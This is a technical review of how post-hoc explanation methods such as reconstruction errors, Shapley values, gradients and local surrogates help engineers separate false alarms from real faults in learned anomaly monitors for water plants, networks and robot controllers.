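# Post-hoc explanation for separating false alarms from real faults in learned monitoring systems

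## Learned monitors, faults and false alarms

A learned monitor is a model, trained on data, that scores the behaviour of a system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system may be a water plant, a computer network, a robot or another trained model. A fault is a defect in that system that the monitor should detect, such as a seized valve, a dead sensor, a controller that picks bad actions or an intruder's tampering. An alarm is false if no such fault is present. A fault that raises no alarm is a missed fault.

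When faults are rare, most alarms are false, and the monitor's score does not show which ones, so someone has to check each alarm. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to help with this. After an alarm, a separate procedure explains the monitor's output, for instance by listing the sensors that raised the score, and an engineer compares the explanation with what she knows about the plant. How much this helps her depends on how the monitor computes its score and why it makes mistakes.

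### From readings to an alarm

Many monitors learn from normal operation alone, because engineers seldom have recordings of enough faults to train on and the next fault may not resemble any earlier one. Engineers record the system while it runs properly and train a model to predict or reproduce its sensor readings. The difference between the model's output and the actual readings is the reconstruction error. It stays small while the system behaves as it did in the recordings, and it should grow when the system behaves differently. The monitor combines the errors into a single number, the anomaly score, and compares it with a threshold.

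Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, built a monitor of this type for the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water-purification plant used for security experiments. The plant has 51 sensors and actuators in six stages. The 2015 recording covers seven days of normal operation, then four days in which the experimenters carried out 41 attacks. The model takes a short window of readings, spaced ten seconds apart, and outputs a value for each signal. For a continuous signal such as a water level, the error is the squared difference between the model's value and the observed value. For an on/off signal such as a pump, the error is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the pump's actual state. The window's anomaly score is the average of the 51 errors.

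The threshold is chosen separately, and Koistinen and colleagues tried two. The first was the one that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that are real. Finding it takes labelled attacks, which a plant in service does not have. The second was based on how much the monitor's score rises from one window to the next. They set it at a rise that only one window in a thousand exceeded during a quiet calibration period. With ten-second windows, this gives a false alarm roughly every three hours, provided the plant keeps behaving as it did during calibration. That is far too many for some users. The study cites a view from industry that a single false alarm in six months can be excessive, which would require a rate about a thousand times lower. With this second threshold, the monitor raised alarms for only 20 of the 41 attacks (five of the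 41 had no physical effect on the plant).

A monitor can also watch a learned controller, a trained model that chooses the actions of a machine or program. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitor models that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Their monitor, MIND, reads the controller's internal activations instead of physical sensors. A second network breaks each activation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the researchers name some of them, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, for what fraction of the recent past it has been active, and how often it switches on and off. The monitor's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers set the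 threshold so that a small fixed fraction of successful attempts would set off an alarm, and they require the score to stay above it for several frames in a row so that one noisy frame cannot count as a failure.

Unusually, MIND's weights were fitted on failed attempts as well as successful ones. This is feasible for a robot that can be allowed to drop a bowl repeatedly, but much less so for a water plant. On one of the three controllers, MIND ranked failing and successful behaviour about as well as a monitor built on the raw activations (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect) but raised half as many false alarms, so monitors with nearly identical summary scores can give their operators very different workloads.

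### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 time windows, 10 of which contain a fault. It detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows. It would then produce 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 10 faults at the same false-alarm rate would still be right in only 9% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. People who judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and overlook how rare faults are commit the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) also finds it in models that inspect buildings and bridges for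 damage.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than analysts can check. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) considers an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day (a 2011 figure), or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a good result by the standards of the literature he reviews, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At twelve alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledges that scoring whole sessions instead of single packets reduces the problem.

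This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because they contain so many faults. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the SWaT test data in which about 12% of the readings come from attacks. At that rate, the monitor in the example above, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would be right in about 93% of its alarms instead of 8%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, but warns that precision is also misleading when attacks make up a larger share of the test data than they do in practice.

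Erbacher collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" that contradict one another, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Some papers use it for the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, others for the share of alarms that are false, and a few give a formula that actually calculates the share of attacks missed. For the monitor above, these are 1%, 92% and 10%. Here the term always has the first meaning.

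The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dominant practice in robotics and points out that it can suppress a true alarm that occurs only once. With explanation, the operator instead leaves the threshold where it is and examines the 109 alarms, which is less work than examining all 10,000 windows. Whether this examination can separate the 9 real faults from the 100 false alarms depends on what caused the false alarms.

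### Where false alarms come from

Five causes account for many false alarms, and each might appear differently in an explanation. Most of these differences are inferred from how the score is computed, but a few are supported by a recorded case.

Noise is the simplest cause of false alarms. Sensor readings fluctuate, so a system just below the alarm threshold will sometimes cross it. The explanation of such an alarm is likely to be weak and unstable, either spreading responsibility thinly over many signals or attributing the alarm to different signals from one window to the next. A very small change in the readings would probably cancel the alarm. MIND's rule about consecutive frames is meant to reduce these alarms. Zhou and colleagues address a related problem by smoothing their score over time, because it spikes briefly whenever the controller they monitor changes its mode of operation.

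A change of mode can itself cause a false alarm when the training data never contained that mode. A cleaning cycle that runs once a month will probably not appear in a week of recordings, so the monitor will flag it as anomalous however routine it is. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a robot built for flat floors that finds itself on a slope. The slope violates an assumption behind the definition of normal, and they argue that the monitor should check such assumptions directly. In an explanation, a mode missing from the training data should show up as a group of signals that move together (the valve, the pump it feeds, the flow between them), and the same group should reappear each time the mode does.

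Systems also change slowly as pipes foul, sensors age and people recalibrate instruments. When Koistinen and colleagues ran the monitor they had trained on the 2015 data on normal data from 2017, its false-alarm rate rose to around one window in a hundred, or three to four alarms an hour. The water-quality sensor AIT201 and a few others repeatedly triggered the alarms. Koistinen and colleagues took this repetition as a sign of drift, though they did not investigate the signals themselves. Drift would be expected to make the same inputs recur across alarms, but so would a part that is slowly wearing out.

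Whether the fourth cause, a sensor fault, produces a false alarm depends on what the monitor is for. If the operator wants to hear about faults in the process, such as leaks and blockages, an alarm caused by a broken sensor is false even though something is broken. Gupta and colleagues describe a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, that a passing car splashes with water; its data are worthless for a few seconds, but the robot is fine. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) observe in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* that when the valve at a tank's inlet fails, the flow sensor next to it is disturbed as well, whereas a failed flow sensor doesn't affect the valve. An explanation that attributes nearly all of an anomaly to one sensor, while readings from its physical neighbours remain normal, therefore suggests that the sensor is at fault.

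A disturbance confined to one sensor only suggests a fault, because an attacker who forges that sensor's readings can produce the same pattern. In one such SWaT attack, on sensor AIT202, the disturbance stayed at that sensor. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou asked 19 plant engineers and security researchers whether they had a way to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and 18 did not. The paper is an opinion piece and the sample is small, but the answers matter in practice because a plant may shut down for hours over an attack and keep running through a fault.

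Finally, the monitor may have learned a coincidental correlation. If two pumps happened to switch on together throughout the training week, the model treats them as dependent, and the error rises when one later runs without the other. The network of Koistinen and colleagues shows which signals it uses to model another signal. Without guidance about the plant's layout, it often linked pumps or valves that behave alike but are far apart and have no causal connection. An explanation that links unrelated parts of the plant is therefore a reason for suspicion, but distance alone is weak evidence that a link is spurious. The same network also linked a differential-pressure sensor in the third stage, DPIT301, with a flow meter in the sixth. That link is real, because an attack on the sensor disrupts the backwash and, in turn, the pumps at the far end.

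### How sure is the label "false"?

All the rates above assume that someone knows which alarms were false. In an experiment, the experimenters log when each attack begins and ends, and count any alarm outside those times as false. Koistinen and colleagues checked the alarms labelled false by hand and found that many came directly before an attack and involved the parts under attack. When they excluded these alarms, the number of false positives from the physical-signal monitor fell by 40%.

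Whether an alarm counts as false can depend on which attack it is matched to. At 12:00:40 the monitor raised an alarm that named the sensor AIT202. An attack on a different component had ended about six minutes earlier, and the entry for that attack lists the alarm as a false positive. The next attack, on AIT202 itself, began at 12:00:55 according to the log, and its entry lists the same alarm as a correct detection. The second reading is surely better, since the alarm names the right sensor out of 51. But a monitor cannot detect an attack fifteen seconds before it starts, so either the times in the log are slightly off or the match is luck.

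With 41 attacks in four days, or one every two to three hours on average, a fair number of alarms raised at random would fall near an attack. Requiring the alarm to involve the right parts guards against this, but the people who built the monitor also applied that requirement. The 40% can be known only in hindsight, because an operator at 12:00:40 does not know that an attack is about to appear in the log.

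Zhou and colleagues defend some of their false alarms on other grounds. Their method searches for formulas that reproduce a controller's commands from its sensor readings, and raises an alarm when the commands depart from the formulas. They discuss two periods on the SWaT plant that their monitor flagged but the data label as normal. In one, an attack had ended and the valve had closed, but the water level in the tank took time to come down. In the other, the monitor raised an alarm as soon as a pump started, before the pipe had burst. Zhou and colleagues call both alarms "justifiable in real-world systems", which seems right, since an operator would want to know about an overfull tank and to learn of the pump before the pipe bursts. The two cases show that a label can mark the manipulation, the damage, or the time until recovery, and that a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on which one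 the labeller chose.

Other false alarms in the same study cannot be justified in this way. Some occurred because readings arrived late, so that a correct rule seemed to be violated, and the study leaves the task of telling these from attacks to a further method. It also reports detection results at the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test data, which nobody could know in advance in a working plant.

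Labels for robots involve conventions too. To train MIND, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues had to decide at which frame a failed attempt starts to fail. They chose the earlier of two times, the last moment at which the robot drops the object and the time by which a set share of successful attempts had reached the stage the failed attempt never reaches. This rule is sensible, but another sensible rule would put the onset elsewhere and turn some early alarms from false to true.

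### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An anomaly score measures how far an observation lies from what the monitor learned as normal. When the monitored system is itself a trained model, the score is an imperfect indicator of mistakes, because the model can handle a strange input correctly or fail on an ordinary one.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector of unusual images would catch. Such a detector rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it. The researchers could simulate one because they knew which images they had altered or brought in from elsewhere. They used 27 test sets and two networks. In the most favourable case, with images of objects that the classifier had no category for, the detector caught a median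 of less than 93% of the errors. It missed the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. With blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of the same images after a moderate increase in brightness, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped.

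The experiments cover only small image datasets and networks of their time, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for other systems, though the distinction still applies. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety monitors for machine perception, also uses it, listing errors on ordinary data as a separate threat from new kinds of object, failing sensors and changed weather. If a monitor's score measures how unusual an input is, an explanation of the score shows why the input was unusual, but not whether the controller then did the wrong thing. MIND addresses the controller's failures more directly, since it learned from attempts that actually failed.

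### Three questions about one alarm

People who ask why an alarm went off may want to know which inputs raised the score, what change would have prevented the alarm, or what happened in the system. An attribution answers the first question by assigning each input signal a share of the responsibility for the score. A counterfactual explanation answers the second by giving a similar input that would not have triggered the alarm. The answer to the third is the root cause, the event or defect that set off the abnormal behaviour.

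The answers can differ for a single alarm. In the second attack in the SWaT recording, the attacker switched on a pump, P102, in the first stage of the plant. The monitor of Koistinen and colleagues raised an alarm within a minute and a half. The three signals with the largest errors were a flow meter in the sixth stage and two valves in the third; the pump was not among them. That list explained the score accurately, because the model had reproduced those readings worst. A counterfactual for the same alarm would presumably have replaced the flow reading with one nearer to what the model expected, which would have cleared the alarm with the pump still running. Only the attack log identifies P102 as the cause, and an operator on shift doesn't have it. She has to work back from the flow meter to the pump, using the explanation and her knowledge of how water moves through the plant.

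## Tracing an alarm to its input signals

Researchers divide an anomaly score among its input signals using reconstruction errors, Shapley values, gradients of the score, or a simple model fitted around the alarm. These methods place different requirements on the monitor and can attribute the same reading's score to different sensors.

Suppose three sensors normally move together. The monitor replaces each reading with the mean of the three, and its anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences (residuals) from that mean. If the sensors read (3, 3, 0), the mean is 2, the residuals are (1, 1, −2), and the score is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which sets off an alarm. The measured quantity may have risen to 3 while sensor 3 stuck at 0, or it may have stayed at 0 while sensors 1 and 2 both failed.

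### Reconstruction errors

The simplest attribution reuses numbers that the monitor already has. If xⱼ is the observed value of signal j and x̂ⱼ is the model's value for it, the signal's error is

sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The operator can rank the signals by sⱼ. When the score is the sum or average of these errors, she can also divide each error by their total to get that signal's share of the score. Neither step requires running the model again or access to its internals. In the example, the errors are 1, 1 and 4, so sensor 3 accounts for two-thirds of the score.

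The other third falls on sensors 1 and 2. If sensor 3 is stuck, these two are healthy and have errors only because its zero pulled the mean down from 3 to 2. Neural networks spread errors in the same way because they reconstruct each signal partly from the others, so one false reading can distort many outputs. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes that in principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that rebuilds the readings from a few common patterns, a large error on one signal may stem from the abnormal behaviour of another. With three interchangeable sensors, the faulty one still has the largest error, but this may not hold in a real plant. In the SWaT attack on pump P102, the three largest errors were all on other components.

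Disturbances also spread through the plant itself, from a valve to the readings of a healthy flow sensor beside it, and then through the controllers that react. No method of dividing the score among the input signals can undo this, so it helps to compute the attribution before the disturbance has spread far.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the signals and the winnings are the anomaly score. Let v(S) be the score when the signals in a set S have their observed values and all others have their baseline values. The share of signal j is the average change in v when its observed value goes in, taken over every order in which the signals could go in:

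φⱼ = Σ [ m! (n − m − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, where n is the number of signals and m is the number in S. The shares add up to the score of the observed reading minus the score of the baseline.

With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline for the three sensors, the starting score is 0. Substituting sensor 1's reading gives (3, 0, 0) and raises the score to 6. Then substituting sensor 2's reading gives (3, 3, 0), which also scores 6. Whichever of the two is substituted first gets the whole 6, and each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 3 on average. Sensor 3 already has its baseline value and gets 0. The attribution is therefore (3, 3, 0), the opposite of what the residuals suggested. With (3, 3, 3) as the baseline, only sensor 3's reading differs from it, so sensor 3 gets all 6.

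Shapley values need no access to the model's internals, but they need many runs. A plant with 51 signals has more than two million billion possible sets, so in practice software estimates the shares from a sample. The most widely used estimator is Kernel SHAP, part of the SHAP software library. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining deep learning-based anomaly detection in energy consumption data*, give it as a weighted regression that chooses the shares to minimise

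Σ k(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φⱼ for the signals j in S) ]²

where φ₀ is the average output on the baseline data. The weight k(S) is (n − 1) / [C(n, m) · m · (n − m)], and C(n, m) is the number of sets of size m. Very small and very large sets get the most weight, because they show most directly what one signal does alone or what its absence does. The baseline is usually a background set of recorded windows instead of a single reading, and v(S) is then an average over that set.

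Two papers adapt the method to anomaly detection. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) divides the anomaly score itself among the signals. It fills in the missing signals by solving an optimisation problem. This works for any score with a gradient, including reconstruction errors and negative log-likelihoods (measures of how improbable a reading is under the model). *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) covers autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild the readings. It takes the signals with the largest reconstruction errors and finds the inputs that most affected those errors.

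Noorchenarboo and Grolinger explain the forecasts of a monitor that predicts a building's electricity use and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off. If actual use was higher than predicted, the inputs that pushed the prediction down contributed to the alarm, while those that pushed it up reduced the error. This method suits a monitor with one output. In a plant with 51 outputs, explaining only the worst prediction leaves out whatever caused the errors on the other 50.

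The averaging in Shapley values can attribute an anomaly to a healthy signal when signals depend on one another. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied two dependent sensors with an anomaly only in the second. In some cases, the probability that a test based on Shapley values wrongly identified the first sensor as anomalous approached one as the anomaly grew. When they used one fixed term of the Shapley sum instead of the full average, the probability of this mistake stayed reasonably small. They also proved that for independent sensors, the single term gives the same error rate as the full Shapley value with less computation.

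### Gradients

An engineer with full access to a neural network can compute the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, multiply it by the input's value to obtain a saliency map:

Aⱼ = xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

where f is the anomaly score, in their case the mean squared error. For the three sensors, the gradient at (3, 3, 0) is (2, 2, −4). Raising sensor 3 slightly would lower the score faster than changing either of the others. Multiplying by the readings gives (6, 6, 0), and sensor 3 drops out because it reads zero. This matters in practice because engineers often rescale each signal so that zero is its average in the training data. A signal stuck at its average would then get no share, however wrong that value was at the time.

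Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average along a straight line from a baseline b to the observed input x:

Aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

A program approximates the integral by taking the gradient at perhaps 200 points between b and x. The shares add up to f(x) − f(b), as Shapley values do. The saliency map above, by contrast, adds up to 12 for a score of 6. For the three-sensor score, integrated gradients give exactly the Shapley values, which are (3, 3, 0) from the zero baseline and (0, 0, 6) from the baseline (3, 3, 3). The two methods agree here because the score is quadratic, but they generally differ for a deep network.

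One common variant, SmoothGrad, averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the input. The other, expected gradients, uses many baselines drawn from recordings of normal operation, so the result doesn't depend on one reference state.

### Local surrogate models

LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one near the input in question. The program makes many slightly altered copies z of the reading, runs the monitor on each, and fits a linear function g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ by minimising

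Σ w(z) × [ g(z) − f(z) ]²

The weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients aⱼ are the attribution. LIME only requires running the model and has no explicit baseline, but someone must choose the size of the alterations. Altering signals independently can also produce states that the plant could never be in, such as a pump running at full speed with no flow.

When the random alterations to the three-sensor reading are small, the coefficients are close to the gradient, (2, 2, −4). An operator who ranks them by absolute value will inspect sensor 3, while one who looks only for signals that raised the score will inspect sensors 1 and 2. An alarm display therefore has to show which convention it uses.

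LEMNA is a surrogate method designed for security applications. It combines several linear models, so it can approximate a score that is nonlinear near the input, and it adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features similar. The penalty suits time windows, where readings a second apart usually have similar effects.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are all designed for models with a single output, but a plant monitor has one output per signal. Fung and colleagues therefore picked the signal with the largest prediction error and attributed the model's prediction for that signal. If the disturbance has already spread through the plant, the largest error may be on a healthy signal, and the method then explains the prediction for that signal instead of the faulty one. It can still identify the faulty signal if the network used it to make that prediction.

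### What the baseline assumes

For the three-sensor score, if all three baseline values equal c, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give sensor j the share (xⱼ − c) × rⱼ, where rⱼ is its residual.

| Baseline | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All four baselines are normal states with a score of zero, so the score can't be used to choose between them. Choosing (0, 0, 0) assumes that the quantity was really at 0 and two sensors failed, while choosing (3, 3, 3) assumes that it had really risen and one sensor stuck. The operator needs other evidence to decide, perhaps the state of a pump that would have caused the rise. The row for (2, 2, 2) repeats the contributions from the residuals, because 2 is the value the monitor reconstructed. In this example, ranking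 signals by error therefore implicitly uses the model's reconstruction as the baseline.

The choice of baseline also changes attributions in larger models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solution keeps switching between two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, the attribution treats the lobes about equally. Another baseline gives a different attribution for the same network, and neither is wrong. The formula includes the factor (xⱼ − bⱼ), so a variable can appear important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

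An engineer can choose the baseline to test a particular aspect of a signal. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) compares three baselines for a network that detects damage from pressure sensors. The first is constant zeros, which represent ambient pressure, so any departure from ambient can receive a share of the attribution. The second keeps each sensor's fluctuations and removes its offset, so the shares depend on the offsets. The third keeps each sensor's mean and removes the fluctuations, so the shares depend only on the fluctuations. With similar baselines, an operator could find out whether an alarm came from a signal's level or its fluctuations.

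### How often the right signal comes first

Fung and colleagues tested these methods on cases where they knew which signal was at fault. They used 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI (a water-distribution testbed) and 89 from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. When an attack changed several signals at once, they counted each changed signal separately.

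They trained five detectors. AR is a linear model that predicts each signal from its own past, and PASAD measures how far a signal has departed from its usual patterns over time. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that take the last 50 time steps of all signals as input and predict the next one. They then compared a ranking of the signals by raw error with eight attribution methods: SHAP, LIME, LEMNA, saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, expected gradients and a counterfactual method.

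The counterfactual method replaces one signal at a time with its normal average and records the change in the score. It can miss faults that duplicate each other. In the three-sensor example with a zero baseline, replacing any one reading leaves the score at 6, so no sensor gets a share of the score.

Earlier work had suggested that raw errors were a good guide. One evaluation on SWaT located eight of ten attacks from the few largest errors, but it left out the rest of the attacks in the dataset. Over the full set of manipulations, Fung and colleagues found much lower rates at the moment of detection:

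| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated signal ranked first | Manipulated signal in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% |

AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because both model every signal separately. When healthy components respond to a manipulation, a model that doesn't represent how signals relate treats each response as a new anomaly. The neural networks did better, but their top-ranked signal was still wrong in at least six cases out of ten. The operators the researchers surveyed preferred a longer list that seldom omits the manipulated signal.

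The researchers compared methods by the average rank of the manipulated signal, divided by the number of signals. Zero is ideal, and a random order would give about 0.5. At detection time, raw error scored 0.187 for the CNN, against 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps. Raw error also had the best score for the GRU and the LSTM. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps had been the three strongest of the eight methods in a preliminary test, where they generally beat raw error. In that test, the researchers altered a single input of an otherwise perfectly predicted window.

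#### Timing

The difference between the two tests comes largely from timing. Ranking by raw error scores the model's predictions for the latest time step (its outputs), while the attribution methods score the 50 time steps before it (its inputs). If the detector reacts within a few steps, the manipulated value appears at once in the error, but the input window still consists mostly of normal readings, so the attribution method has few manipulated readings to score. Of the CNN's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 steps.

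Late detection can make it harder to trace an alarm to the signal that caused it. In one SWaT attack, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, and the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. The GRU raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later. By then many other signals had changed in response, and the overall error no longer pointed to AIT504.

Fung and colleagues repeated the comparison with an input window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM, which made it the best individual method for all three. Raw error improved slightly for the CNN, to 0.164, and got slightly worse for the other two networks.

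An operator cannot choose this window during an incident because she doesn't know when the manipulation began, but she can wait and compute the attribution again. When Fung and colleagues excluded the detections from the first 50 steps, LEMNA scored 0.101 for the CNN at the ordinary moment of detection, which can be used without knowing when the manipulation began. She could also try several windows afterwards, using readings stored in the plant's archive.

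#### On/off actuators and small manipulations

Results also varied greatly by type of component. With the window aligned to the start, LEMNA's average rank for the CNN was 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, but 0.291 for actuators with discrete states, such as a valve that is open or closed. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods fail here because they treat a state as a number. A gradient describes the effect of opening the valve very slightly, and a surrogate model may test a valve position that doesn't exist. Raw error did poorly on both kinds of actuator, with average ranks of 0.306 and 0.330. Poor results on actuators are a problem for operators because attackers act on the plant directly through pumps and valves.

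Every method also had more difficulty attributing smaller manipulations. In a further experiment on the simulated plant, the researchers moved five sensors to a false value gradually instead of all at once. The CNN took an average of 1,232 seconds to raise an alarm, compared with 200 for the sudden change, and LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order. A slow ramp resembles a drifting instrument, so the result is relevant to ordinary faults as well as careful attackers, although it comes from only five sensors.

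#### Combining methods

Since raw error works best for sensors and the other methods for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They rescaled the shares from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA and added them up. For actuators they multiplied the saliency and LEMNA shares by a factor β:

combined share = raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

For sensors, β was 1. The combination gave a lower average rank than any single method at most time steps, whether or not the researchers used the true starting time. The best values of β were between 1.5 and 3.25. The researchers recommend setting β to 2.5 and computing the attribution 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They found these settings on the same attacks they used to score the method, so the gain may be smaller at another plant.

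#### No false alarms in the test

Every case in this evaluation contained a real manipulation, and a method succeeded if it ranked the manipulated signal near the top. A false alarm has no manipulated signal, but the method still ranks the signals. The study doesn't measure whether that ranking differs from one for a real attack, for instance by spreading attribution more evenly across signals. Its results on missed attacks suggest that the ranking depends little on whether the monitor raises an alarm. LEMNA ranked the manipulated signal about as well for manipulations the CNN missed as for those it detected (0.106 against 0.112). Attribution might therefore help with faults the monitor misses, but its accuracy on real attacks doesn't show how often it would recognise a false alarm.

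Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, used the same measure and removed false positives before scoring. Their surrogate model adds terms for pairs of signals to LIME's linear function, so it can represent signals that matter only in combination, such as a pump and a pressure sensor. On SWaT attacks that changed several signals at once, it ranked a manipulated signal first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, but that comparison is based on eight detected attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, its average rank was worse (0.341, against 0.291 for SHAP and 0.302 for LEMNA), so the extra terms make the ranking less accurate when only one signal is at fault.

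The accuracy of attribution methods also varies greatly between plants. SHAP ranked the manipulated signal first in about 6% of cases on SWaT and about 71% of single-signal attacks on WADI. An engineer therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure without testing the method at her own plant.

### Grouping the readings of one sensor

Ordinary SHAP treats each reading at each time step as a separate input. A ten-second window with 69 values per second has 690 inputs, so the program computes 690 shares and then adds up those from the same sensor. While computing the shares, it mixes observed and baseline readings within a single sensor's history, which creates jumps that no real sensor would show.

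*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the readings before computing any shares, so a sensor's whole ten-second history enters or leaves the calculation together. It applies the same Shapley formula to groups instead of single inputs. For SWaT, this reduces 690 inputs to 44 sensors and actuators, and ShaTS estimates their shares from a sample of 880 sets. Engineers can also group by plant stage to find the part of the process at fault, or by time step to find when the trouble began.

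ShaTS ranked an attacked component first in 14 of the 21 detected SWaT attacks, and Kernel SHAP did so in 6. ShaTS ranked the attacked plant stage first in 19 attacks, compared with 8 for Kernel SHAP. In the attack on pump P102, where raw errors had pointed to a distant flow meter, ShaTS assigned the pump 82% of the total attribution. With most settings, ShaTS took less than a second per window, which is fast enough for a plant that records one reading per second.

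The results are not directly comparable with those from raw errors because the two monitors trained on different kinds of data. The ShaTS detector trained on labelled attacks as well as normal operation. The researchers also split the recording into 1,000-second segments and took training and test data from each, so the detector had probably seen other parts of many of the attacks in its test. It could learn that a running P102 means an attack, and an attribution would then correctly point to P102. A monitor trained only on normal data could not learn this. Attacks also made up 12.1% of the windows in the background set, so the baseline was the average of the recording, including attacks, rather than normal operation.

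ShaTS sometimes assigned a large share of the attribution to the wrong component. In one attack on pump P101 and the level sensor LIT301, it assigned 88% to P102, which the attackers had not targeted. In another, on P101, a valve and a different level sensor, it assigned 92% to P102. An operator who took a concentrated attribution as reliable would have been misled both times, but would still have looked at the right stage of the plant.

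### Baselines that match the situation

A plant has many normal states, and their average may not match any of them. For example, if a tank fills by day and empties by night, the average level is the wrong baseline at both times. Several recent methods therefore use a separate baseline for each alarm.

To explain an alarm about a building's electricity use, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger use the 100 most similar training windows as a baseline, giving more weight to inputs that matter more for predicting consumption. An alarm on a cold weekday evening would be compared largely with similar evenings. Across five datasets, ten prediction models and five explanation techniques, this reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average. An operator would notice the improvement, because randomly chosen baselines can give a different explanation each time the program runs. But a method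 with consistent explanations can still name the wrong input every time. The matching also includes the abnormal inputs, so it could favour windows that share the abnormality and make it look normal.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, leave out the sensor under examination when they look for similar windows. To score sensor j, they find the normal windows in which all the other sensors behave most as they do now, and take sensor j's readings from there:

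φⱼ = average over K windows of [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j's readings replaced) ]

W is the window that raised the alarm, and K is 3 in the experiments. Windows with dozens of sensors are hard to compare directly, so the method first compresses each window to a few numbers, using either an autoencoder or UMAP, a technique that keeps similar windows close together.

In the three-sensor example, the normal states are those with three equal readings. To calculate sensor 3's contribution, the method finds the normal state in which the other two sensors read (3, 3), which is (3, 3, 3). Replacing sensor 3's reading of 0 with 3 lowers the score from 6 to 0, so its contribution is 6. For sensor 1, the other readings are (3, 0), and the nearest normal state has all sensors at 1.5. Replacing sensor 1's reading of 3 with 1.5 lowers the score only to 4.5, so its contribution is 1.5, as is sensor 2's.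 The method in effect takes a majority vote, which is sensible when sensors fail independently. If sensors 1 and 2 share a power supply and failed together, the largest contribution is assigned to the only healthy sensor.

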